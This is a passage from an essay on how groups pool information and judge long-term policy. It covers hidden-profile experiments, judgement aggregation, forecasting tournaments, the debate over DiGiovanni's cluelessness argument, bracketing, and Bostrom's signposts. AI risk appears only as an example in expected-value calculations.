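Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose each member has a 50 per cent chance of mentioning any fact she knows. In a group of four, a fact that everyone knows has a 94 per cent chance of coming up, while a fact that only one person knows has a 50 per cent chance. In a group of eight, the chance rises to 99.6 per cent for the shared fact and stays at 50 per cent for the unshared one.

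People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer. After the discussion, members of the groups with divided information remembered more of the winner's good points but no more of his bad ones. They had read most of those good points beforehand. Seven of these groups chose the best candidate, and each had started with at least two members who favoured him.

Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies, covering 3,189 groups, in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. The groups mentioned more of the shared facts than of the unshared ones, by two standard deviations. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later study of group decisions, cites the meta-analysis as evidence that larger groups talk for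 longer and spend more of the discussion on shared facts.

The problem affects clinicians as well as students choosing imaginary candidates. *Zoom and its Discontents*, an article on how heart specialists make decisions by video, cites a study in which clinical teams made more wrong diagnoses when the case contained a hidden profile. It also notes that the meta-analysis found no difference between groups that met in person and groups that communicated by computer.

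Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and found that groups that talked more about facts that not every member knew made better decisions. Paying people to choose well seems to help less. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, paid people for choosing the best candidate and gave every characteristic a fixed rating so that members agreed on what was desirable. Their groups still chose the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

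Believing that the available facts can settle a question helps a group answer it. Stasser and Stewart tested this with a murder mystery in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992). Groups who thought they had enough evidence to solve the case did better than groups who thought they could only make a judgement. The chair of a panel on the next thousand years can't honestly tell its members that they have enough evidence to settle the question.

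Starting with members who disagree is a more practical remedy, though the evidence for it is mixed. Stasser and Titus split the initial support between the two weaker candidates in some groups and saw no improvement. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested 135 groups in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever solved the problem, while groups whose members began with different preferences did better. The second study was larger and designed to test disagreement, so it probably deserves more weight. An organiser could ask people for their views first, then choose a panel whose members disagree.

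### Listing ideas separately

In the 1950s the advertising executive Alex Osborn popularised brainstorming, in which people call out ideas together and postpone criticism. He believed this made each person more productive. Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block tested the idea in 1958 by comparing groups of four with sets of four people who worked alone. They merged the lists from each set of four, counting duplicates once. The merged lists averaged 68.1 ideas, compared with 37.5 for the groups.

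Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe reviewed 22 experiments in 1987 that compared groups with people working separately, and found that the people working separately produced more ideas in 18 of them. Their own experiments suggested that groups produce fewer ideas mainly because members have to take turns speaking. When people in separate rooms had to wait for a light before speaking, as though somebody else were talking, they produced about half as many ideas.

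This supports Bond and colleagues' advice to list objectives alone before a meeting. The advice matters most for a consideration that only one member would think of and may forget or drop while waiting to speak. But several steps in the nanotechnology ladder are replies to earlier steps, and people can't reply to a list they haven't seen. Panel members could therefore exchange their lists in writing and all add to them before anyone discusses the verdict.

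### When majority votes contradict each other

Members may still disagree after sharing their considerations, and the obvious way to settle this is to vote. Suppose a panel of three agrees that a government should start a nanotechnology project if and only if two things are true: rivals will develop the technology anyway, and an early start will make people prepare for its dangers. The members vote as follows.

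| | Rivals will develop it | An early start prompts preparation | Start the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First member** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Second member** | Yes | No | No |
| **Third member** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when each member of a group is consistent, the majority can accept two premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them. Christian List and Philip Pettit called this the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), they proved that no voting rule can accept every consistent set of opinions, count all members equally, treat every proposition in the same way and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

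The panel can avoid contradicting itself either by voting only on the premises and deducing the conclusion, in which case it starts the project, or by voting only on the conclusion, in which case it does not. Which method is more likely to be right depends on the facts. Suppose each of three members has a 70 per cent chance of being right about each premise, and their errors are independent. The panel's chances of reaching the correct conclusion are then as follows.

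| Premises that are actually true | Vote on premises | Vote on conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 61% | 49% |
| One | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% |

Voting on the conclusion does better in the last two cases because members can reach the right conclusion despite misjudging the premises. For example, if only the premise about rivals is true, a member who gets both premises wrong still correctly rejects the project.

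The gap grows with the size of the panel when both premises are true. A member with a 70 per cent chance of being right about each premise has only a 49 per cent chance of accepting both. With 101 such members, a vote on the premises almost always gives the right conclusion, while a vote on the conclusion does so only 42 per cent of the time. List showed in 2005 that the two votes become almost certain to contradict each other as such a panel grows, if members' chances of being right about each premise are between 50 and about 71 per cent.

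In *Democratic answers to complex questions* (2006), Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz compared voting on premises with voting on the conclusion. They found that voting on premises is always better for reaching the truth for the right reasons, and usually better if only the conclusion matters. The distinction matters for a long inquiry because other people may use its answer about rivals in a later decision, where a mistake that happened to lead to the right conclusion the first time won't help them.

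This argument for voting on premises assumes that the panel knows how the premises lead to the conclusion. People often disagree about that on long-term questions. A fourth member might think that an early start makes sense only if rivals will *not* develop the technology, because a race would leave nobody time for safeguards. She could vote with the majority on both premises and still have a good reason to reject the project.

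Neither vote helps with evidence that members haven't shared. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different exonerating fact. Each person therefore has more evidence for guilt than against it and votes "guilty", even though the five facts together favour innocence.

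Averaging their probabilities wouldn't help either. Suppose the odds of guilt start even, and each incriminating fact doubles them while each exonerating fact halves them. Each person arrives at odds of two to one, or a 67 per cent chance of guilt, so the average is also 67 per cent. All five facts together give 33 per cent. If ten people each knew a different exonerating fact, the average would still be 67 per cent, but the full evidence would put the chance of guilt at about 0.4 per cent.

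### Teams that forecast well

Evidence from forecasting tournaments is more favourable to teams. From 2011 a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a competition in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as elections, wars and changes of government. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues describe the winning project's first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014).

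Researchers randomly assigned people to forecast alone, alone but able to see others' forecasts, or in teams that discussed their reasons online. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. If an event happens, a forecast of 80 per cent has an error of 0.2² = 0.04, and a forecast of 40 per cent has an error of 0.6² = 0.36. Teams were more accurate than people working alone, by 23 per cent according to Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner in *Superforecasting* (2015). A short course on probability also improved accuracy. Teams made up of the top 2 per cent of forecasters did better still.

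Several differences might explain why these teams did well when the hidden-profile groups did so badly. The forecasters had weeks rather than a single meeting, and could look things up. They didn't have to agree, because each member gave a separate forecast and the researchers combined them. They also learnt their scores when questions closed. No experiment changed these conditions one at a time, so it is hard to say which mattered most. A panel on the far future could copy all of them except the scores.

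### Four months of argument about extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament addressed long-term judgement more directly. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate the chances of disasters by dates up to 2100. Eighty were experts in subjects such as AI, biological weapons and nuclear war, and the other 89 were superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments.

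Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. Finally, teams read each other's written arguments. Nobody could score forecasts for 2100, so the organisers partly rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say and for writing persuasive explanations.

At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent and the median expert at 6 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 0.38 and 3 per cent. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and his colleagues, reports that neither group materially changed the other's views.

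Participants seem to have weighed the same considerations differently, and researchers have since studied why more closely. A lack of sharing, which was the failure in the hidden-profile experiments, probably can't explain most of the remaining gap, because participants had months to exchange arguments, had good reasons to do so, and wrote the arguments down for others to read. The tournament also can't be used to measure how much teams improved the forecasts, since everybody went through the same stages and no group worked alone throughout.

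In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts whose dates had passed and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did so that July. People who did well on the questions that had been settled didn't give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-term risk than people who did badly.

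A decision-maker therefore can't use these track records to choose between the two views of extinction. The underestimates of AI progress are only weak evidence that the more worried participants were right, because how likely a technology is to kill everyone depends on many things besides how fast it advances.

### Separate work followed by one integrator

A natural compromise is for specialists to work separately and for one person, the integrator, to read everything and decide. Experiments with hidden profiles suggest that the timing of her first opinion matters. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people some of the information about several job applicants, then a record of a discussion that revealed every fact. People whose initial facts pointed to the wrong applicant hardly ever switched to the right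 one.

*Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) reports a closer test, with the discussion removed. Students used 45 facts to choose between three applicants for a professorship. In most conditions, the facts were spread across three overlapping lists, each of which pointed to the wrong applicant.

| What people received | Correct choices |
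|---|---|
| All the facts on one list | 87% of 15 people |
| All three overlapping lists at once | 78% of 18 people |
| One list, then the other two after stating a preference | 25% of 16 people |
| One list each, then a discussion in threes | 7% of 15 groups |

People who saw all three lists before forming a view did about three times as well as people who stated a preference after the first. Faulmüller and colleagues suggest that people look harder for faults in facts that contradict their opinion, and so find more faults. The wording of the lists may have added to the effect, because people who stated an early preference had received the first list as "your information".

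They also calculated how groups would do if every member learnt all the facts but still tended to defend their first opinion. If each member has a 25 per cent chance of finding the right applicant, a group of three that decides by majority will choose him 16 per cent of the time. If one correct member can always persuade the others, the figure is 58 per cent. Many groups would therefore choose the wrong applicant even if their members shared all their information.

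The samples are small, and the gap between 25 and 7 per cent could be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that an integrator should read all the reports before she forms an opinion, and that she shouldn't have written one of them. A specialist in one part of the question arrives with a view to defend, but an outsider is a layperson on every part and, if Hardwig and Millgram are right, can't tell which reports to trust.

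The students did not face this dilemma, because all the facts were true, short and easy to understand. They had about as much to read as an integrator might find on two pages of a real report. The integrator would also depend, as Ana did, on what the specialists chose to include.

Some evidence from working groups suggests that it helps to have one person in charge. *Group dynamics findings from coordination in problem solving and decision making meetings* (2012) reports that, among groups solving a hidden profile, those that ended up with one leader did better than those with none or two. But the groups chose their own leaders, so whatever made a group settle on one person may also have made it better at the task. The controller helped Babu and colleagues' language models, which suggests that such a leader could be useful even without deciding anything, by asking quiet members for facts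 they haven't mentioned.

An inquiry could also appoint several integrators who read the same reports and decide separately. If each had a 78 per cent chance of being right and their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right about 88 per cent of the time. But they would share any error in the reports, so the gain would be smaller. If they reached different verdicts, however, they could trace the disagreement to particular facts and ask the specialists about them, which a lone integrator would have less reason to do.

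## Whether judgement is possible when some considerations are unknown to everyone

An inquiry could avoid every failure described so far and still reach the wrong verdict because of a consideration that nobody has thought of. This could happen even if its specialists found every known consideration and its integrators read all the reports, traced the interactions and agreed. Someone who had considered the first six rungs of Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder might have thought her list complete, but the seventh would have reversed her answer.

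Some philosophers think we can ignore considerations that nobody knows about, because we have no idea whether they count for or against an action. Others think these considerations leave us unable to judge the long-term effects of anything we do.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers call people clueless about a choice when they can't tell which option has the better total consequences. In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished simple cluelessness from complex cluelessness.

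Simple cluelessness comes from chance side effects. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes when she meets other people that day, and such small changes eventually affect which children are born. One of those children might become a tyrant, but walking past could also lead to a tyrant, and nobody has any reason to think this less likely. The two possibilities cancel in expectation, so the helper can decide based on the foreseeable effects.

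In complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons to think that one of two acts will have better indirect effects, specific reasons to think the other will, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, giving people mosquito nets to prevent malaria saves children's lives, but it may also change the size of later populations. More people could mean more happy lives and more inventions, or more strain on the land and climate. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they are equally strong.

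Long-term policy usually involves complex cluelessness. On the nanotechnology ladder, the danger of new weapons is a reason against funding and the danger of irresponsible rivals is a reason for it, but the two reasons need not be equally strong.

### What unawareness adds

Greaves's cases can arise even when people know all the reasons on both sides. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni 2025) extends the problem to possibilities that people have not thought of, or have thought of only in outline. DiGiovanni is a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent suffering in the far future.

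Possibilities that nobody has thought of belong to the catch-all category. People in the fault tree experiments gave "all other problems" too little weight, but even if they gave it more, they still wouldn't know whether the possibilities in it favour one act or another. The correction for flawed arguments has a similar gap, because it requires an estimate of the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong.

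Even a familiar hypothesis can be too coarse for us to assign it a value. "A superintelligent AI with the wrong goals takes over" could mean that it turns everything within reach into paperclips, or that it leaves humanity 1 per cent of what it controls. Suppose the first outcome is worth 0 and the second 10. The hypothesis is then worth 2 if the first outcome gets 80 per cent of the weight, and 8 if it gets 20 per cent. DiGiovanni thinks our evidence gives us no reason to choose one weighting over the other.

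Dividing the future into categories that cover everything avoids the catch-all, but each category still contains possibilities that nobody has imagined. This is true, for instance, of dividing superintelligences into those with goals aligned with human values and those without. Adding more detail helps less than one might expect, because ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 categories, and someone still has to estimate the probability and value of each.

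### The case for suspending judgement

The argument in *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) is about impartial altruists, people who want to do what is best for everyone their actions affect, however distant. It has three premises.

1. The normative premise: to justify preferring one act to another on impartial grounds, we must expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give that act the higher expected value.
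2. The conceptual premise: if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds to expect that this idealised self would rank one act above the other or rank them equally. We shouldn't invent precise values or force ourselves to make a best guess.
3. The empirical premise: our understanding of the total consequences of any two acts really is that coarse.

If all three are true, impartial altruists cannot justify preferring any act to another by its total consequences. They may still have other reasons to act, and DiGiovanni points out that honesty and compassion can guide people who are clueless about those consequences.

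He makes the second premise precise by replacing a single expected value with a set of expected values, one for each acceptable way of filling in the details. One act is better than another only if its expected value is higher under all of them.

For example, suppose a foundation can start a nanotechnology project now or wait. It believes that starting now would raise the chance of the technology arriving in a well-prepared world from 40 to 50 per cent, and lower the chance of it arriving in an unprepared world from 40 to 30 per cent. The other 20 per cent belongs to the catch-all in either case. Let D be how much better the prepared world is than the unprepared one. Let C be how much better the outcomes in the catch-all would be, on average, if the project started now. Starting now then beats waiting by

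0.1 × D + 0.2 × C

The foundation thinks that any value of D from 5 to 30 is reasonable, and any value of C from −15 to 15. (These figures are invented.)

| Values chosen | Advantage of starting now |
|---|---|
| D = 20, C = 0 | +2.0 |
| D = 5, C = −15 | −2.5 |
| D = 30, C = 15 | +6.0 |

The advantage of starting now can be anything from −2.5 to +6. Because this interval contains zero, neither option is better. They aren't equally good either. If they were, a bonus of 0.5 for starting now would make it better, but the interval would then run from −2 to +6.5, which still contains zero.

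The foundation has to look at the interval for the *difference* in value between the options, because comparing their separate intervals can mislead. Suppose waiting is worth *u* and starting now is worth *u* + 2, where *u* is anything from −50 to 50. The two intervals overlap almost completely, yet starting now is better whatever *u* is, because ignorance that affects both options equally doesn't change which is better.

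The result also depends on how wide the ranges are. If the foundation could show that C lies between −2 and 2, the smallest possible advantage would be +0.1, so the foundation should start now. Anyone who argues for suspending judgement therefore has to show that such narrow ranges are unreasonable.

### An example from AI safety

DiGiovanni's own example is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they have the wrong goals. He considers four kinds of future: rogue AI takes control, benevolent humans do, malevolent humans do, or something else happens. He gives ranges for how good each future would be and for how the research might change the probability of each one except control by malevolent humans, which is determined by the other three changes.

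In one case, the research makes rogue AI 2 percentage points less likely, benevolent humans 1 point more likely, malevolent humans 0.1 points more likely and other futures 0.9 points more likely. With values of 0.7 for rogue AI, 2.0 for benevolent humans, −0.2 for malevolent humans and 0 for the rest, the net effect is

(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2.0) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058

If a future under benevolent humans is worth only 0.2, the answer becomes −0.0122. Benevolent humans could do worse than rogue AI if, for example, they thought less carefully before permanently fixing their values. DiGiovanni also varies two other assumptions.

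| Assumption that changes | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a future under benevolent humans | 2.0: net effect +0.0058 | 0.2: net effect −0.0122 |
| Effect on the chance of rogue AI | Falls by 0.5 points: +0.0005 | Rises by 0.5 points: −0.0045 |
| Where 0.2 points taken from rogue AI go | All to benevolent humans: +0.0010 | Mostly to other futures: −0.0003 |

The research might make rogue AI more likely if it made companies complacent. It might also affect the race between AI developers and so lead to a war. So even if everyone agreed that rogue AI would be terrible, they would still need to know that the research reduced the danger without causing something worse.

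DiGiovanni says he pulled the exact numbers "out of thin air", and that this is the point, since nobody has grounds for more precise ones. But a range also needs justification. In the first case, the research does good if a future under benevolent humans is worth more than 1.42, so someone with a sound argument for a value of at least 1.5 would have grounds to favour the research in that case. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill have argued that reasonable ranges would still favour work on AI risk. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how easily such work could backfire.

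### Why the unknown might not cancel out

If nobody knows which way the unknown considerations point, one might assume that they cancel, like those about the stranger's descendants. C would then be zero and the foundation's advantage would be between 0.5 and 3, so it should start now.

DiGiovanni replies that not knowing the direction of an effect is different from knowing that both directions balance. Discovering a new consideration should also change what people expect of those they haven't discovered. For example, if a policy that seemed helpful turns out to have a hidden danger, it may have others.

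This doesn't by itself show that cancelling is wrong before the discovery. Someone with a coin of unknown bias can reasonably give heads a 50 per cent chance, even though she will change her estimate after the first toss. The reply is stronger once people have made some discoveries, as they have with nanotechnology, because those discoveries are evidence about what else they might find.

Robi Rahman, a reader of the argument, saw this as good news because, if discoveries show which way our estimates are wrong, we should correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence supports corrections in several directions and doesn't settle what the overall correction should be.

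Judgement is difficult partly because the known considerations may not be a representative sample of all considerations. Suppose a panel knows of eight considerations in favour of a policy and four against. It might have found half of all those in favour but only a sixth of those against, in which case it has missed eight in favour and 20 against. But it could have the same list if it had found a sixth of those in favour and half of those against, and then it would have missed 40 in favour and four against.

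DiGiovanni suggests that people who want to act may notice more arguments for acting, while people who fear risk may notice more arguments against it. What they happen to read and what their colleagues already believe also affect which ideas occur to them. To correct for the resulting bias, a panel would have to measure it, which would require knowing how many considerations it had missed on each side.

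Everyday choices are less vulnerable to unknown considerations. Someone who eats a sandwich can't rule out every hidden danger, but she understands roughly what food does to her body and has eaten many sandwiches safely. DiGiovanni argues that people who try to improve the whole future lack both a deep understanding of what determines the result and a record of success, and that they have a history of discovering considerations that reversed their conclusions.

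### Where "too coarse" begins

In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (June 2026) invited essays that challenged DiGiovanni's argument or offered a way to live with it. The selected entries, collected in EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), differ on which premise is weakest.

In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler (2026) questions the empirical premise with a story about a train that stops at a series of choices. The first is whether to press a button that is certain to wipe out humanity. Anyone who thinks extinction would be bad can answer that. At the next stop, the passengers could prevent a superintelligent AI from trying to kill everyone. Whether they should is slightly less clear, because the AI might fail and leave humanity better prepared for later dangers. At a later stop, they could persuade the American government to spend more on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons,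 which might draw attention away from worse risks or make rival states more suspicious.

At some point the passengers' preferences become arbitrary, but none of them can say exactly where. One reader objected that the first choice is easy only because its description reveals the long-term result. Buhler suggested the AI's attempt as a better case, since nobody knows how it would end.

DiGiovanni's principle is that a comparison is too coarse if the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. In the foundation's case, this dependence means that the interval contains zero. But the ends of the interval are hard to justify, so it remains unclear exactly which comparisons are too coarse.

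Buhler's story doesn't refute the argument, because a blurred line can still have clear cases on either side. But it does show how strong the conclusion is. If *no* real choice can be justified by its total consequences, then every choice people actually face has to fall past the line. Buhler doesn't claim to have found an exception, but thinks somebody should look for one by starting with a clear case and gradually making it more realistic.

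### Reasons that nothing has yet defeated

Another reply from the competition is that people can compare acts without adding up all their consequences. Someone who prefers a well-tested malaria charity to an untested one can point to good evidence that the first saves children's lives. Her preference remains justified if nobody can name an equally strong reason against it. The possibility of unknown objections should make her less confident, but it doesn't defeat her reason, just as the possibility of an unknown astronomical event doesn't stop us from expecting the sun to rise.

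DiGiovanni accepts that there are reasons for preferring some acts, but says that a preference is justified only if the *balance* of reasons favours one of them. He says he is relying on evidence that the missing considerations are weighty, not on the mere possibility that something is unknown. He also thinks the hypotheses we do know about are too coarse, even if we ignore everything else.

Acting on undefeated reasons is attractive because it would give a clear answer at every rung of the nanotechnology ladder, based on the latest reason that nobody had yet rebutted. But it would have given the opposite answer one rung earlier. People can use the method to decide what to do given the considerations they have, but not to judge how likely the verdict is to survive the next one. The expectation that the sun will rise is different because it has held every morning so far.

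Others defend best guesses by pointing to forecasters, who predict wars and elections better than chance without being able to list everything that could affect them. If an intuition about the far future were right even 51 per cent of the time, and its mistakes were no larger than its successes, following it would do good on average. DiGiovanni answers that we have no direct evidence that such intuitions reach 51 per cent. They may reflect the biases that determine which considerations people notice, and so could be right only 45 per cent of the time. Forecasters' success is some evidence for intuition, but we don't know how much of it carries over to questions about the far future.

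### What better-informed people would prefer

Perhaps we can rely on people who will know more than we do. Suppose a panel can't compare two programmes but is confident that its successors, whatever they discover, will agree that the first was better. It would be strange for the panel to remain undecided.

This is compatible with the normative premise, which refers to what an idealised version of ourselves would think. Agreement among successors would be good evidence of its views, provided they didn't merely inherit the same assumptions. But such agreement is hard to foresee. People at each rung of the nanotechnology ladder also know more than those on the rung below, yet they reach the opposite conclusion.

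Deference to better-informed people also creates a puzzle for anyone who thinks options can be impossible to compare. In a case the philosopher Caspar Hare described in 2010, you can't rank two objects. Somebody tosses a coin to decide which object goes into which of two closed boxes, then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. Taking that box seems sensible, since you have the same chance of each object either way. But you know that if you could see inside, you would be undecided, because a dollar isn't enough to make either object better than the other. So you would have to give up either your preference for the right-hand box or the rule that you should share the attitude you know you would have with more information.

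DiGiovanni answers that principles of deference can't justify an impartial preference because they don't establish which act has the better expected consequences given what we know now. This answer depends on the normative premise that only better expected consequences could justify such a preference.

### Whether impartiality means counting everything

One entrant argued that the normative premise is unmotivated, because being impartial doesn't require considering every possible consequence. A judge is impartial if she is competent, diligent and free from bias. An economist might call a comparison impartial if it doesn't change when two people swap places. A person could meet either standard while considering only some of the consequences.

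Because "impartial" has different meanings, the word can't establish the premise. But DiGiovanni addresses people who already care about the total effects of their actions, and another meaning of the word gives them no reason to stop caring. To persuade them, a critic would have to explain why some of those effects don't matter.

People also can't avoid the problem by disregarding consequences. Tremlett and Aldred quote a competition judge who thought that, on any plausible morality, we should save two drowning children rather than one, other things being equal. Anyone defending such a morality therefore has to explain how the number of children can matter without all the unknown effects of saving them mattering too.

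### How the competition ended

The organisers received 76 essays. The judges gave first prize to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose essay challenges the step from the premises to the conclusion (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*).

Suppose there are two acceptable ways of valuing the consequences. Act A is worth 10 on the first and 0 on the second. Act B is worth 0 on the first and 10 on the second. Act C is worth 4 on both. No act beats another on both valuations, so DiGiovanni's rule calls them all incomparable. But tossing a coin between A and B has an expected value of 5 on both valuations, which is better than C. An impartial altruist can therefore be justified in preferring the coin toss to C, even without knowing which valuation is right. (The numbers are invented.)

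Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, liked the argument but doubted whether people could identify acts like C in practice, or whether they had to prefer the coin toss. Thornley also recommends choosing an act that is uniquely best on at least one acceptable valuation. Clifton thought this gave an act very little support, since it could be terrible on all the others.

Magnus Vinding proposed stating the degree to which one act is better than another, instead of calling the two incomparable. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of the two acts' intervals by the sum of their half-widths. Suppose act A is worth between −2 and 10 and act B between −3 and 3. The midpoints are 4 and 0 and the half-widths are 6 and 3, so A is better to the degree 4/9, or about 0.44. Under DiGiovanni's rule, a single contrary valuation can remove a preference that holds under thousands of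 others, whereas a measure like this can change gradually.

Clifton's main doubt was that nobody can say where the intervals end. If the worst value of A were −14 instead of −2, its midpoint would be −2 and the measure would favour B. Extreme possibilities, which people find hardest to assess, would then determine the result.

The judges said that the essays had not significantly changed their minds. They did not award the larger prize of up to $50,000 for an exceptional entry, and it remains open. Their verdict is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because one of the three judges was DiGiovanni and another, Clifton, had worked with him on related research. The third, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen, did not help write the argument. Aldred agreed that the arrangement wasn't ideal and said he had tried to recruit other experts.

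### Setting aside what nobody can assess

People still have to choose even if the argument is right. In 2025, Sylvester Kollin and his co-authors proposed a method called bracketing, in which people set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide by the rest. Someone considering a donation for malaria nets could set aside the effects on distant generations and give because the nets save children now.

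The result can depend on how people group the consequences. Suppose a choice between acts A and B affects three groups, and there are two acceptable ways of valuing the effects. The table shows how much better A is than B, again with invented figures.

| People affected | First valuation | Second valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Children today | +4 | +1 |
| Their descendants | −2 | +2 |
| Future people elsewhere | −1 | −4 |
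| All three groups | +1 | −1 |

The total is positive on one valuation and negative on the other, so one of the three groups has to be left out to get a clear verdict. Leaving out future people elsewhere gives totals of +2 and +3, which favours A, but leaving out today's children gives −3 and −2, which favours B.

Top-down versions of bracketing start from the largest collection of people for which there is a clear answer. In the table, this leads to the conflict between A and B. Bottom-up versions consider each person separately, set aside those for whom the better act is unclear, and add up the rest. If we treat each row as one person, this removes the descendants but leaves +3 on the first valuation and −3 on the second, so there is still no answer.

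The bottom-up approach can also recommend an act that is worse overall on every valuation. Suppose one person gains 1 from act A on both valuations. A second loses 5 on the first valuation and gains 3 on the second, and a third gains 2 on the first and loses 6 on the second. Because it is unclear whether A is better or worse for the second person, and likewise for the third, the approach ignores both and recommends A. But together they lose 3 on either valuation, which outweighs the first person's gain. As with the shipping and port offices, judging the parts separately misses an effect that is clear when they are considered together.

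An entrant writing as Impartial Partially shared second place for an essay defending the bottom-up approach. The entrant argued that reasons to help others come from individuals. If one person has a clear complaint against an act and nobody else has a clear complaint against the alternative, it is hard to explain to that person why a total should override it. DiGiovanni became more favourable to the approach after reading the essay, but he still doubted that it would guide action, because malaria nets may clearly benefit some future people and clearly harm others.

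Mogensen raised a further difficulty about who counts as the same person in different outcomes. If two acts lead to different children being born, the verdict may depend on whether we compare named individuals or whoever fits a description such as "the worst-off child".

Even a successful version of bracketing wouldn't produce a judgement about long-term effects as a whole. It would more likely support helping people who can be helped soon, because distant effects are the hardest to assess.

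### Simple rules for clueless people

In 2020, David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen distinguished between making the best choice and deciding reasonably. They proposed that people who can't work out which act is best may still be reasonable to follow a heuristic, a simple rule such as choosing the act with the best foreseeable results over the next few years. Such a rule spares them from examining the whole future before every decision.

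A rule that ignores information can also be more accurate than a method that uses it. Suppose an act does 2 units of good soon and has no net effect later. An analyst who counts only the near-term effects will correctly approve it. Another analyst tries to include the long-term effects as well. Her estimates of the total are correct on average but normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, so she will wrongly reject the act about 42 per cent of the time.

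But if the act later does 4 units of harm, its total value is −2. Someone following the simple rule still approves it every time, while the analyst correctly rejects it about 58 per cent of the time. The rule is therefore better only if long-term effects rarely reverse the short-term verdict.

DiGiovanni similarly objects that a rule favouring an act doesn't show that the act has better total consequences, unless there is some reason to think the rule tracks those consequences. Nobody can test the rule against the far future, and its success over shorter periods could mislead if different causes matter later.

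Thorstad and Mogensen could answer that people have to decide somehow and that more complicated methods haven't passed the test either. This is a good reason not to require an elaborate calculation before every act, but it doesn't show that the simple rule leads to correct judgements about the long-term future. Someone who follows the rule should therefore keep looking for considerations that would reverse the answer and, where possible, prefer acts that allow them to change course later.

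## What partial progress toward integration would look like

People who can't tell which policy is best for the long-term future may still find out that the world would be better with more of some things and less of others. They may also be able to estimate how many considerations they have missed, or say which discoveries would change their minds.

### Signposts

Bostrom calls a quantity a "signpost" if it can guide people who have no complete theory of what to do. They must be able to see whether an act would raise or lower it, and have strong reason to believe that more of it is better, or that more is worse. Expected value fails the first requirement. More of it is better by definition, but that doesn't show which acts would increase it. The number of people in a room is easy to see and change, but it fails the second requirement because it is hard to know whether more people would be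 better.

Signposts resemble the rough signs, such as material and control of the centre, that chess players use to judge positions they can't calculate to the end. A chess program combines these signs in an evaluation function, a simple formula that gives each one a weight. Chess masters supply the weights, or the program learns them.

Bostrom's starting rule for the long-term future, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. Because this is still too abstract to act on, he breaks it down into three aims, which are greater wisdom, more international peace and cooperation, and faster progress in technologies that reduce existential risk than in those that increase it. He offers maxipok only as a rule of thumb. If some futures would be far worse than extinction, for example, it might be right to accept slightly more risk of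 extinction to avoid them.

In his 2014 talk he went through a dozen possible signposts. He called his views tentative and expected others to disagree.

| Bostrom's best guess | Quantities |
|---|---|
| More, or faster | Methods of controlling AI; peace and cooperation; the effective altruism movement; biological enhancement of human thinking; the leading AI project's lead over its nearest rival |
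| Less, or slower | AI; computer hardware; funding for emulating whole brains on computers; synthetic biology; nanotechnology |
| Hard to tell | Economic growth; prevention of catastrophes too small to threaten humanity's existence |

The signs he left open are for things that most people would call plainly good. He said that preventing smaller catastrophes looked good, but then said that its sign was very hard to know. A small disaster might prompt people to build safeguards against a larger one. A disaster big enough to bring down civilisation might leave the survivors' descendants more careful, or less.

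Whether progress in one technology is good or bad can depend on the state of another. Bostrom wanted slower progress in hardware because faster computers would probably bring AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and would let people build it with less understanding of it. But he added that if nanotechnology were about to destroy humanity, it might be better to gamble on AI as soon as possible. A hardware specialist therefore can't judge whether faster progress in hardware is good without also considering the risk from nanotechnology.

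Signs are also less informative than the weights in a chess program. If an act increases cooperation and slows nanotechnology, the signs are enough to recommend it. But synthetic biology looked dangerous to Bostrom and might also help enhance human thinking, which he favoured. Judging an advance in synthetic biology requires knowing how much each effect matters, and we have no record of outcomes to learn that from, as we do with finished chess games.

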